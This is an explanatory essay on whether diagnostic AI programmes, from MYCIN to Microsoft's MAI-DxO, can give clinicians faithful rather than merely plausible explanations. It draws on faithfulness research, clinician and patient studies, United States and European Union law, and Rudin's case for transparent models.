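# Whether a diagnostic AI programme can explain its decisions faithfully to clinicians, and when an after-the-fact explanation is adequate

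## What it means for a diagnostic programme to explain itself

A diagnostic programme is software that takes findings about a patient, such as symptoms, test results or images, and proposes a diagnosis or estimates the probability of one. Clinicians who use one often want to know why it gave a particular answer, and regulators increasingly want its makers to provide a way to find out. What a clinician can learn depends on how the programme works, which varies widely from one programme to another.

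The simplest kind of diagnostic programme is a points score, which gives each finding a fixed number of points that a clinician can add up on paper. A classifier is a statistical model that computes a probability from many inputs at once. Its rule comes from training rather than from a developer writing it by hand. The training procedure uses thousands of past images or health records with known diagnoses, and adjusts the numbers inside the model until its outputs match those diagnoses as closely as possible. A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, takes a description of the case in ordinary words and answers in ordinary words, usually with reasons.

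Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, or MAI-DxO, is a current example of a diagnostic programme built on a language model. King and Nori (2025), in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence*, presented it as a research demonstration without approval for clinical use. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe its workings. A single language model plays a panel of five doctors:

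- "Dr. Hypothesis" keeps a list of the three likeliest diagnoses, with a probability for each, and revises it after every new finding.
- "Dr. Test-Chooser" picks up to three tests that would best separate those diagnoses.
- "Dr. Challenger" argues against the leading diagnosis and looks for evidence that contradicts it.
- "Dr. Stewardship" objects to expensive tests that would add little.
- "Dr. Checklist" makes sure that the test names are valid and that the panel's reasoning is consistent.

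After a debate, the panel asks a question, orders tests or commits to a diagnosis. To test the system, Nori and colleagues turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step exercises. Another language model holds the case file and releases a finding only on request, and a separate model compares the final diagnosis with the published one. The exercise scores whether the diagnosis is right and how much the tests cost, but not the reasons the panel gives along the way.

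Microsoft's researchers published newer results in *Science* in October 2026. According to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), MAI-DxO, now running on OpenAI's GPT-5, correctly diagnosed 83.2% of the journal cases and 80.3% of 325 emergency admissions. Generalist physicians scored 36.1% and 46.8%. These were simulated encounters. *Microsoft afirma que su IA diagnosticó casos médicos complejos más del doble* (Infobae, 2026) reported that GPT-5 without the panel reached 78.9% on the journal cases. On the emergency cases, the panel made almost no difference. So most of the accuracy comes from the underlying language model, whose internal calculation, unlike the panel's debate, is not easy to read.

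### A score with a complete explanation

The Centor score for sore throat shows what a complete explanation looks like. It helps a clinician judge whether a sore throat is likely to be strep throat, a bacterial infection that antibiotics can treat, or a viral infection that they cannot. Gomez, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, describe it as a sum over four signs and symptoms. (A modified version also takes the patient's age into account.) The original score gives one point for each of these:

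- pus on the tonsils;
- swollen, tender lymph nodes at the front of the neck;
- a history of fever;
- no cough.

Take a woman of 24 with pus on her tonsils, swollen and tender nodes, and a fever. She also has a cough, so she gets no point for the last criterion:

1 (pus) + 1 (nodes) + 1 (fever) + 0 (cough present) = 3

"Three of the four signs are present" is the entire calculation. A clinician who hears that sentence can check the total and work out what it would have been for a slightly different patient. It would be four without the cough, and two with the cough but without the fever. Each sign adds one point regardless of the others, so it does not matter which three the woman has. The same short rule covers all sixteen possible combinations of present and absent signs.

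### What changes with hundreds of inputs

Now suppose a classifier works from a hospital record with 300 possible findings. In the simplest case, it still only adds, starting from −3 and adding a contribution for each finding the patient has. It then converts the total *t* into a probability with the standard formula 1 / (1 + e^(−t)), so a total of zero means 50%. The list of all 300 contributions is a complete explanation of this model, but no clinician could take it in during a consultation. A designer will therefore want to shorten it, perhaps to the five findings that contributed most.

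A shortened explanation can mislead even when everything in it is true. For example, an imaginary patient might have 120 of the findings. The five strongest add 0.3 each, which makes 1.5, and the other 115 add 0.02 each, which makes 2.3. Her total is −3 + 1.5 + 2.3 = 0.8, and the programme puts the probability of disease at 69%. A screen that shows the five strongest findings as "the reasons" lists real contributors in the right order. But a clinician who took them for the whole basis of the output would be wrong, because with those five findings alone the total would have been −1.5 and the probability 18%.

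In many classifiers, the effect of one finding on the output can depend on another finding, which statisticians call an interaction. Fever might raise the probability sharply in a patient who has just had surgery and hardly at all in one who has not. Fever then has no single contribution that a list could show. With 300 findings, there are 44,850 pairs that might interact, as well as larger groups. Image classifiers pose a further difficulty because their inputs are the brightness values of individual pixels, which mean nothing to a doctor on their own.

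### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation shorter than the calculation it describes can be convincing without being correct. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates these qualities, calling an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output and plausible if people find it convincing. Clinicians will usually be convinced by an explanation that agrees with what they know about the disease.

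An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful, as in this invented example. A classifier estimates the probability of strep throat from a photograph of the throat. Most of the positive photographs in its training data came from an emergency department, where nurses held the tongue down with a wooden spatula. Most of the negative ones came from patients who photographed themselves at home. For a new patient, the programme gives a probability of 90% and displays the explanation "pus on the left tonsil". The pus is there, and any doctor would accept the reason. But when an engineer paints over the pus, the output only falls to 89%, and when she paints over the spatula instead, it drops to 35%. The spatula is a shortcut, a feature that predicted the label in the training data but is not a sign of the disease. Removing a finding to see whether the output changes, as the engineer did, is called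 an ablation test.

An explanation can also look wrong but be faithful. A programme that monitors hospital records warns that a patient may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and gives the explanation "blood lactate test ordered at 3 a.m." Lactate does rise in sepsis, but the explanation mentions only the order and the hour, so a clinician would probably take it for a software error. The explanation is nevertheless faithful if deleting the order from the record lowers the programme's estimate from 60% to 20% and changing the test result has no effect. A night-time order may even predict sepsis quite well, because doctors tend to order the test in the middle of the night when a patient already worries them. In that case, the warning reflects the night doctor's suspicion but looks like new evidence to the day doctor, who could discover this only from the odd-looking explanation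 on the screen.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that researchers should treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. An explanation is nearly always simpler than the model, so it leaves something out, and a determined critic can nearly always find an input on which the explanation doesn't match the model. If one such counterexample made a method unfaithful, hardly any method would pass, and users couldn't use the verdict to judge which methods are better. They propose asking how faithful a method is, for which models, tasks and kinds of input, and whether that is enough for the intended use. In the hospital-record example above, the five findings on the screen account for 1.5 of the 3.8 points that the patient's findings added, or about two fifths. A list of fifty findings would account for more. Faithfulness can also vary with the input, so a method for explaining throat photographs might work well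 on sharp pictures but badly on dark ones.

The same paper warns that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because they would already have to know how the model works, and then they would not need the explanation. Doctors who rate explanations are therefore measuring plausibility. Much of the work on medical language models has this limit. *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) reviews the available tests and distinguishes the reasoning a response expresses from the process that produced the answer. One of the larger tests, MedR-Bench, compares a model's written reasoning on 1,453 cases with reference reasoning from published case reports. A high score means that the reasoning resembles a good doctor's, but not that the written steps led to the answer. Jiang and colleagues found only one clinical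 study that used ablation to test whether the steps led to the answer, and its questions were multiple-choice.

### Three questions in one "why?"

A clinician who asks "why?" may be asking what caused the output, what medical evidence supports the diagnosis, or how often the programme is right. The distinction between faithful and plausible explanations applies most directly to the first question. A claim about evidence can be true even if the programme didn't use that evidence in its calculation, and an accuracy figure describes the programme's results across many patients.

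For the woman with the sore throat, the cause of the output is the presence of three of the four signs. Those signs, pus, swollen nodes and fever, are also medical evidence of strep throat, but the medical evidence can include findings that played no part in the score. A positive throat culture the next day, for example, would be the best evidence for the diagnosis. The question about accuracy requires records of how many earlier patients with each total turned out to have the infection, because the total itself is only a count. In the study by Gomez and colleagues, the screen with the modified score showed a likelihood of 11–17% for some patients and 5–10% for others.

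For the Centor score, the three answers are similar, so a clinician loses little by confusing them. For a classifier, they can be entirely different. The throat-photograph programme with the spatula shortcut could truthfully report 90% accuracy on photographs from the same two places, and its statement about pus would be good medical evidence. But the clinician could not learn from either what had caused the output, and she would need to know that to predict that the programme will fail at a clinic that uses no spatulas.

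Gomez and colleagues tested three ways for a programme to explain itself on 121 clinicians who treat patients remotely. Each clinician saw one design for a programme that detects strep throat in smartphone photographs. The first design showed the programme's accuracy alongside that of the rapid strep test. The second used bars to show how much four features contributed to the diagnosis: redness, pus, enlarged tonsils and a "strawberry" tongue. The third showed similar photographs with the same diagnosis, and others with the opposite diagnosis for comparison. The screens were mock-ups, for which the researchers set the outputs by hand and picked the similar photographs by eye. This is a normal way to test a design before building the software, but it means that the bars did not describe any real calculation. They therefore could not have been faithful, and clinicians could not tell this from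 the screen.

### Where explanations come from

How far a clinician can trust an explanation about causes depends a good deal on how it came about. There are four possible origins.

- A person can read the explanation off the model. This works for the Centor score and for other transparent models, whose whole calculation a person can follow.
- A separate method can compute it after the output. Such explanations are post-hoc. The commonest type is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for its share in the output. For images the result is usually a saliency map, a heat map over the scan or photograph.
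- The model can write the explanation itself. Language models do this when they set out their reasons along with a diagnosis, and researchers call the text stated reasoning or chain of thought.
- A second model can write it. A hospital might pass the output of an image classifier to a language model, together with the patient's record, and have it draft a paragraph for the notes.

In the last arrangement, the explanation has the weakest connection to the classifier's calculation. Unless the hospital also supplies data from inside the classifier, the second model has only the case and the diagnosis to work from. It can write a good medical argument for the diagnosis, and it could write an equally fluent one if the classifier had relied on something medically irrelevant, such as a spatula.

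Stated reasoning is harder to classify. A language model produces its text piece by piece, and each piece depends on the text before it, so its reasons can influence the diagnosis only if they come first. Even then, they may leave out the deciding factor. Writing for Microsoft about MAI-DxO, King and Nori say that an orchestrator of this type can improve transparency and that it "promotes auditability". That seems right for the system's actions, because a log of the questions it asked and the tests it ordered, in sequence and with their costs, records events that an auditor can check. The panel's debate, however, is a language model's stated reasoning, so an auditor who reads it learns what the five doctors argued but not whether the arguments settled the diagnosis.

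### Four positions

People who agree on all of this still disagree about what medicine should do. Some think a diagnostic programme should explain its decisions, because the clinician who acts on them has to answer for them to the patient. Others take the stricter view that only a transparent model explains itself faithfully, so hospitals should prefer such models for serious decisions and stop relying on post-hoc explanations of opaque ones. A third group thinks tested accuracy matters more than explanation, and would use a programme that has done well in careful trials even if nobody can say how it works. A fourth group thinks an approximate explanation can be adequate if it is faithful enough for its purpose.

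## The view that a diagnostic programme should explain its decisions

The demand that a diagnostic programme explain its decisions goes back to the 1970s, when researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN. MYCIN questioned a doctor about a patient with a serious infection, worked out which bacteria were probably responsible and recommended antibiotics. At any point the doctor could ask why it was asking for a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion. Supporters still cite MYCIN as proof that a medical programme can explain its decisions. *The Question Medical AI Can't Answer*, an opinion article in Scientific American, does so and concludes that explanation "should just be a matter of priority for the developer".

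### How MYCIN replayed its rules

MYCIN's medical knowledge was a collection of if–then rules that its developers had obtained from specialists. Scott, Clancey and colleagues, in *Methods for Generating Explanations*, print several of them. Rule 037 has four conditions:

- the organism is gram-negative, which a laboratory finds out with a standard staining test;
- it is rod-shaped;
- it can grow with or without oxygen;
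- the patient did not catch the infection in hospital.

If all four conditions hold, there is "strongly suggestive evidence" (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria that includes *E. coli*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, a number for how strongly one should believe the conclusion when the conditions definitely hold.

MYCIN applied its rules backwards. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that could lead to a conclusion about its identity and checked their conditions. If it had no information about a condition, it made that condition a new goal and tried to settle it with further rules or by asking the doctor. It recorded every goal and the rules it had tried in a "history tree", along with the reason for each rule that failed.

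Two commands let the doctor read this record. WHY moved up the tree, from a question to the goal behind it, and HOW moved down, from a conclusion to its grounds. One consultation in the chapter runs as follows:

1. MYCIN asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. It is the fifteenth question.
2. The doctor types WHY. MYCIN replies that the answer will help to determine the organism's category. It then prints Rule 037, separating the three conditions it has already established from the one still open.
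3. The doctor types WHY again. MYCIN replies that it needs the category in order to identify the organism, and prints Rule 003, which uses the category for that purpose.
4. The doctor types HOW 1.3, to ask how it knows that the organism can grow with or without oxygen. MYCIN names Rule 027, which had given this a certainty of 0.8, against 0.2 for an organism that grows only without oxygen.
5. The doctor types HOW 1.1, to ask how it knows that the organism is gram-negative. MYCIN replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

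These answers were faithful because MYCIN translated them directly from the rules it had just applied. The developers wrote every rule with a library of 60 building blocks, and each block had an English template. If a developer had changed the 0.8 in Rule 037 to 0.6, the explanation would have changed with it. However, the explanation routines could not read the code that chose and ran the rules, so a programmer wrote a description of that process into them by hand. A later change to the process could have made the explanations wrong until somebody updated the description.

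A trained classifier could also keep a record of its steps, but the record would be of little use. Ploug and Holm (2025) write in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI* that listing every weight in a neural network, a model made of layers of simple calculating units, would explain its output completely, but people could not interpret most of the numbers. In MYCIN, each step was a medical statement because a person had written it as one. *Scientific American*'s advice to keep track of the path to an answer therefore works for programmes built like MYCIN but does not solve the difficulty with trained models.

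### What the replay left out

MYCIN's explanations also had a gap, which William Clancey discovered when he built GUIDON, a programme that used MYCIN's rules to tutor medical students. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a paper from 1983, he reports his surprise at how little the explanations helped students. They correctly named the rules that had run, but the reasons for those rules had never been in the programme.

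His simplest example is a rule for prescribing: if the patient is less than eight years old, don't prescribe tetracycline. The drug binds to growing bone and permanently discolours the teeth, which most parents want to avoid. MYCIN contained the rule but not the reason for it, so a doctor who asked about the advice could get only the rule. The reason matters in unusual cases, because a doctor needs it to decide whether a life-threatening infection outweighs the risk of stained teeth.

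Clancey found a similar gap in the order of MYCIN's questions. MYCIN tried its rules in numerical order, and the numbers only reflected when each rule had been typed in. A doctor reading a completely faithful replay could mistake this order for a diagnostic strategy and suppose that MYCIN had a medical reason for considering one type of meningitis before another. Clancey later recalled that he had labelled his printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", and thought a better label would have been "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

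He also wrote a programme that supplied medical reasons for MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules on bacterial meningitis. One rule links alcoholism to a bacterium that normally lives in the mouth and throat. The new explanation added that an alcoholic patient may breathe secretions from the throat into the lungs and has weaker defences against infection. This is much more useful to a student, but MYCIN had inferred the bacterium directly from the patient's alcoholism, with no step about the lungs. The added sentences gave a medical justification for the rule, and they would have been the same whatever had led MYCIN to apply it.

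Wallis and Shortliffe (1981) instead built a prototype that reasoned from causal rules, so the causes in its explanations had also been used in the calculation. Clancey doubted that this would work in general, because doctors often cannot confirm the intermediate steps of a disease and have to assume that they happened. He observed that experts mostly go directly from findings to a diagnosis. When he asked physicians to justify rules that they believed and followed, they very often could not, or took so long to give a reason that it was clearly not a step they had consciously taken.

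Supporters of explanation often compare a programme to a colleague, as *Scientific American* does, because a clinician can ask a colleague the reasons for their advice. But the colleague may work out those reasons only when asked. The answer can still be medically sound, which suggests that clinicians value such answers at least partly for the medical evidence in them.

### What clinicians ask for

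Clinicians have asked for explanations since researchers first surveyed them. Teach and Shortliffe's *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* reports a survey of 146 physicians from around 1980. The physicians rated 15 possible requirements for a medical programme from −2 (unimportant) to +2 (important). They rated the ability to explain its decisions highest, at 1.42. "Should never make an incorrect diagnosis" scored −0.45, so many of them evidently thought a programme could be acceptable without being infallible. The sample leaned towards enthusiasts, since 85 of the physicians had signed up for a course on medical computing. The other 61 had not signed up, and were the 41% of a group of Stanford doctors who returned the questionnaire.

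In more recent studies, the answers depend on what the researchers ask. For *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six health professionals and had 41 complete a questionnaire. The professionals ranked clinical validation and freedom from bias above explainability as grounds for trust, but still consistently wanted explanations. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) drew on interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts tended to offer technical characteristics and performance figures, while the clinicians wanted to know how to act on an output within their normal work.

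For that purpose, true medical evidence may be enough even if the explanation is unfaithful. For example, the throat-photograph programme correctly reported "pus on the left tonsil", although it had based its decision on a spatula. Supporters give four main reasons for requiring explanations, and each raises the question of whether true evidence would be enough.

### Reasons for acting

A clinician has to be able to justify how she treats a patient, and citing the programme's output alone is a poor justification. In *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, the philosopher Sune Holm (2023) treats this as a matter of responsibility. The clinician combines the programme's output with everything else she knows about the patient and presents the result as grounds for a decision, so she must understand the evidence she relies on. Legal concerns also matter. *Understanding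 the Impact of Physicians’ Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025) notes that doctors already order extra tests and refer patients to specialists partly to protect themselves against negligence claims, and examines what such doctors want from an explanation.

Much of the clinician's need for an explanation is a need for medical evidence. If a patient with a sore throat has pus, swollen nodes and a fever, those signs justify a strep test whether or not the programme used them. The clinician can check the signs herself and record them in the notes. An explanation that pointed her to them would meet this need even if it were unfaithful to how the programme reached its decision.

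A doctor who wants to count the programme's output as further evidence needs to know how much it adds to what she has already seen. Suppose she puts the chance of strep at 20%, then looks in the throat and sees pus, which triples the odds and raises the chance to 43%. The programme then gives a positive result, which, taken alone, would also triple the odds. If the programme reacted only to the pus, she has already counted that evidence, and the chance remains 43%. If it reacted to an independent sign that she cannot see, the chance rises to 69%. With a faithful explanation, she would know which figure to use. A merely plausible one could lead her to count the pus twice or ignore new evidence. She would not need an explanation if a study had measured the programme's accuracy separately in patients with pus, but makers seldom report results for every such group.

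Even a faithful explanation does not show what to treat. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* gives the example of a sepsis warning that lists low blood pressure as the leading factor. The list shows what moved the programme's estimate, but not whether the low pressure is a cause or a consequence of the illness, and so not whether raising the pressure would help. A clinician will still naturally read the list as an account of how the illness developed.

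### Disagreements between clinician and programme

Explanations seem most useful when the clinician and the programme disagree. Two of the studies in *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration*, a rapid review, found that explanations matter more then. A senior doctor interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* said that they would have to rethink if the programme gave a plausible explanation. A clinician who has no reasons to examine has little basis for either giving way to the programme or overruling it.

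MYCIN handled disagreements well because it let a doctor find their source. Suppose she is sure that the infection is not caused by one of the Enterobacteriaceae. She could use the WHY and HOW commands to check the conditions of Rule 037, and might find that she had typed in the wrong stain result, or that the patient had in fact caught the infection on the ward. She would then know what to correct. If she accepted every condition but still rejected the conclusion, she would be disagreeing with the rule itself, and could take it up with the people who wrote it.

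An unfaithful explanation of an opaque classifier's decision can help a clinician see that the programme is right, but not that it is wrong. Suppose she thinks a sore throat is viral, but the programme diagnoses strep and gives pus on the left tonsil as the reason. If she looks again and finds pus she had missed, she has good reason to change her mind, even if the programme never used it. If she finds no pus, she can conclude that the programme has made a mistake only if the explanation is faithful. Otherwise, the programme might have relied on a different, valid sign, and the explanation might be wrong about which sign it used.

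Clinicians may not choose the explanations that best help them catch errors. Another senior doctor in the interviews preferred one type of explanation because "it fits with my ground truth", meaning that it agreed with what the doctor already believed. That agreement makes an explanation plausible, whether or not it is faithful. Trials have measured whether clinicians catch more errors with explanations than without, which is a separate question from which explanations they prefer.

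### Bias

A programme can treat groups of patients differently for no medical reason. *Scientific American* mentions staff who unconsciously assess emergency patients differently according to skin colour, and an algorithm trained on their records can learn the same bias. According to the article, explanations would help expose this.

A diagnostic programme might give lower estimates of heart disease risk to patients with few earlier appointments because such patients in its training data, many of them poor, had received fewer tests and so fewer diagnoses. A faithful explanation would cite the small number of appointments, and a clinician could object. An explanation that cited normal blood pressure instead might be true of the patient and convincing, but it would hide the programme's reliance on the number of appointments.

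Even a faithful explanation may not reveal bias, because bias often appears only across many patients. A programme might recognise a rash by its redness, which is harder to see on dark skin. For a dark-skinned patient who has the disease, it would give a low probability and the explanation "no redness detected". That explanation describes the calculation accurately, and a clinician would see nothing odd in it. A table of missed diagnoses by skin tone would reveal the bias without any explanation. Faithful explanations become important when the developers then have to find out why the programme misses more cases in one group.

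Some clinicians already ask for general information of this kind. *Clinicians’ Voice* (2024) describes a 2019 study in which Cai and colleagues interviewed pathologists about a programme for diagnosing prostate cancer. The pathologists wanted to know what data the developers had trained it on and whether its decisions tended to be conservative or liberal. The answers would be the same for every patient, so the developers could put them in the manual.

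### What patients need to know

Sune Holm bases his case for explanation mainly on shared decision-making, the ideal that clinician and patient consider the options together and choose one that suits the patient's values. He takes an example from the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, in which an opaque programme ranks removal of both breasts first among the treatments for a woman with breast cancer and lists the side effects. Her clinician can tell her that the programme has an excellent record, but not why this operation is more likely to succeed than a smaller one. Holm thinks she needs to know why before she can make an informed choice. He accepts that a validated output may be enough to justify other kinds of decision, whereas his opponents think validation is enough in general.

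If the programme's ranking agrees with published trials, the clinician can explain the trials to the woman, and it hardly matters how the programme reached the same answer. But when the ranking comes from a pattern that no trial has examined, the clinician has no independent evidence to give her. She would then need a faithful explanation of the ranking to learn which features of her case favour the larger operation.

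Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm (a different Holm) start from the questions that patients are likely to ask. A patient may want to know why the doctor thinks she has this disease, which alternatives the doctor considered, why the doctor followed the programme's advice, how good the programme is, whether it has a racial bias and who made it. Few of these questions are about the calculation. Behind them Ploug and Holm see three kinds of puzzlement:

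- **Uncertainty.** The patient faces a serious decision and wants to know how firm the diagnosis is. She needs the programme's accuracy and the doctor's reasons for relying on it.
- **Surprise.** The patient expected something else, perhaps because a neighbour with the same symptoms had a different diagnosis. She needs to know why it is this disease and not that one, and a programme often gives no reason for discarding the alternatives.
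- **Suspicion.** The patient thinks that something has gone wrong, or that a company's interests have influenced the result. She needs a way to contest the outcome, which might include a right to a second opinion.

Ploug and Holm conclude that current explanation methods leave many reasonable questions unanswered. One of their premises, that these methods describe what a programme uses in general and do not explain an individual result, is too strong. They themselves write that LIME, a common feature attribution method, alters the inputs around one specific output and fits a simple model to the results. That is an attempt to explain an individual result, whatever its quality. Their conclusion does not depend on this premise, because a patient given a perfect account of the calculation would still not know who paid for the programme or why her doctor trusted it.

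There is still little evidence on what patients prefer. *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a November 2026 study that used clinical scenarios with physicians and with people standing in for patients. Both groups valued explanations in terms of causes and mechanisms. The stand-ins were significantly more satisfied with counterfactual explanations, which describe how a different finding would have changed the result, such as "Without the fever, the programme would have put the risk at 20%." Satisfaction measures plausibility, so the study does not show that counterfactuals are more faithful. They do have a practical advantage, because an ablation test can show whether they are true.

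Many patients may care more about who is in charge than about explanations. Thompson (2026), in *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*, reports a survey of 5,330 American adults, of whom 56% would be comfortable with AI making diagnostic or treatment decisions if their doctor could overrule it. Only 9% would want it to decide without a doctor's review. The power to overrule is less useful if the doctor seldom uses it. Ankolekar (2026) points out that a clinician who has already deferred to the programme may present its conclusion to the patient as an independent assessment. The patient would then hear good medical reasons from a doctor she trusts, without learning that the doctor had put them together to fit the programme's output.

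### What United States law requires

American law contains a version of the clinician's demand, although it applies to fewer programmes than one might expect. Since 2016, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has excluded some clinical software from its definition of a medical device. Software for health professionals falls outside the definition if it meets all of these conditions:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory diagnostic device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
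- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to the professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them.

A maker who meets the conditions can sell the software without review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The law also allows a programme whose basis nobody can review, but treats it as a device, so its maker has to go through the FDA's usual process for devices.

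The condition on images excludes a large share of diagnostic AI. A programme that reads X-rays or throat photographs is a device however well it explains its decisions, so its maker gains nothing under this test by adding an explanation. The test matters mainly for programmes that work from records and typed descriptions. MYCIN would have been a good candidate because it asked the doctor to type in the laboratory results.

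FDA guidance, revised in January 2026, explains how the agency interprets the conditions and intends to apply the law, though it does not bind makers. For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of the programme's logic or methods, the data behind it and the studies that validated it. It also recommends that the programme point out missing or unusual information about the patient. The FDA takes into account that a clinician may have no time to review anything in an emergency. The 2026 revision is more lenient towards programmes that give one recommendation instead of a list, provided only one option is medically appropriate.

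Neither the statute nor the guidance requires a faithful explanation of the individual output. "Basis" could mean the calculation, but "independently" suggests something closer to medical evidence, from which the clinician should be able to reach the recommendation by her own judgement. A summary of the method and its validation describes the programme in general. For a short score like Centor's, that summary gives the whole calculation. For a classifier with 300 inputs, a maker could accurately describe the training method and list the patient's main findings, and the clinician could still not know what decided the result.

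### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on makers and users of "high-risk" systems. A medical device that uses AI is high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale, which is true of most diagnostic software. Article 13 requires the maker to design the system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system’s output and use it appropriately". A deployer is the hospital or other body that uses the system. The maker's instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks and any features that help to explain its output.

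Article 13 requires enough transparency to interpret and use an output. The phrase "where applicable" leaves room for a device without an explanation feature, if its instructions make clear what a result means and when not to trust it. Some researchers read more into the article than its wording supports. For example, *Which explanations do clinicians prefer*, a comparison of explanation methods, states that the Act will require every AI system in clinical practice to explain its reasoning process to users. The article also does not mention faithfulness. One can argue that a misleading explanation breaches the duty because it makes an output harder to interpret appropriately, but that is an inference from the article's purpose.

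Article 86 comes closer to a right to an explanation. A person significantly harmed by a decision can obtain from the deployer an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the right covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as credit scoring and recruitment. Medical devices are high-risk under a different part of the Act, so Article 86 doesn't cover an ordinary diagnostic programme. Annex III does include systems that decide which emergency patients to treat first, and a patient whom such a system wrongly gave low priority could invoke the article. The deployer would then have to explain the system's role and the main elements of the deployer's decision, but not necessarily how the system calculated its output.

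The high-risk duties are not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amending law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). Makers of diagnostic programmes therefore have until August 2028 to comply with Article 13.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22, after an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually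 applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have led to a different result.

This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring faithfulness. An explanation of what the company "actually applied" has to be true of the calculation, so a list of respectable reasons for refusing credit would not be enough. The court's suggestion about different data amounts to a counterfactual explanation, which an expert could check by running the case again. By the same standard, a programme that had relied on the spatula would be wrong to answer "pus on the left tonsil", even if the patient did have pus.

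The ruling applies to few diagnoses, however, because the right covers only decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects, and in most hospitals a doctor makes the final decision. There may be exceptions, because the same court held in an earlier credit case, C-634/21, in 2023 that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if the person who receives it relies heavily on it. A patient could argue that this describes a clinic where doctors almost always follow the programme. She would first have to show how often they do, and the obvious evidence would be the clinic's records of accepted and rejected outputs.

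## The view that only a transparent model explains itself faithfully

Most laws that require explanations do not specify whether the explanations must be faithful. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks this undermines the laws, because a company can comply with an account that does not match its model. She argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that people should stop explaining opaque models used for serious decisions and build transparent ones instead.

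### Why a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere

Rudin mainly has in mind explanations that are themselves simple models, built to imitate an opaque one. To make one, engineers run the opaque model on thousands of patients, record its outputs and train, say, a short decision tree to reproduce them. If the tree matched the original for every possible patient, the hospital could use the tree instead. In practice the tree is simpler, so the two will disagree about some patients, and Rudin therefore concludes that "explanations must be wrong."

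Two models can give the same answer for different reasons, so even perfect agreement would not make the tree faithful. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a simple model that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may use only facts such as age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data. If so, the journalists' model could have predicted the scores well by using race even though COMPAS did not.

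The argument is weaker against explanations that make a narrower claim. When the engineer painted over the spatula in the throat photograph, the programme's output fell from 90% to 35%. That statement is exactly true, even though it doesn't reproduce the whole model. Rudin objects that partial explanations leave out too much. She shows two almost identical saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, one explaining the label "Siberian husky" and the other "transverse flute". Such a map shows which part of the picture mattered, but not how the network used it.

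### From "wrong somewhere" to "not for serious decisions"

If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong 10% of the time. Rudin argues that a user who cannot tell which explanations are wrong cannot trust any of them, and therefore cannot trust the model either.

Clinicians rely on tests that are wrong for one patient in ten, provided they know the error rate and have some idea when the errors happen. A computer can also easily run both the imitation and the original on each patient and withhold the explanation when their outputs differ. This check misses an imitation that gives the same output as the original for a different reason. Rudin's worry is justified in those cases, because nobody knows how often they occur until someone runs ablation tests.

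Rudin's last inference, from distrusting the explanation to distrusting the model, does not follow. A hospital tests a model's accuracy by comparing its diagnoses with confirmed ones, and a bad explanation doesn't change the result. Rudin also concedes that post-hoc explanations can be useful. She describes a pneumonia classifier that relied on the word "portable" on X-rays, which indicated the type of machine, and says that even an "explainable" model would have revealed the problem.

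She has other reasons for preferring transparent models. Clinicians often know something that is not in the record, and with an opaque model they can't tell how far it should change the estimate. Long lists of inputs also make mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 items, so if staff mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain at least one error. On data from one Florida county, a model with three short rules about age, sex and earlier offences was as accurate as COMPAS.

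The laws Rudin suggests are milder than her title. One would forbid an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if a transparent model performs equally well. A weaker one would require companies that introduce opaque models to report how accurate transparent methods are. Either law would let a company sell a more accurate opaque model, so their effect depends largely on how often transparent models can match opaque ones in accuracy.

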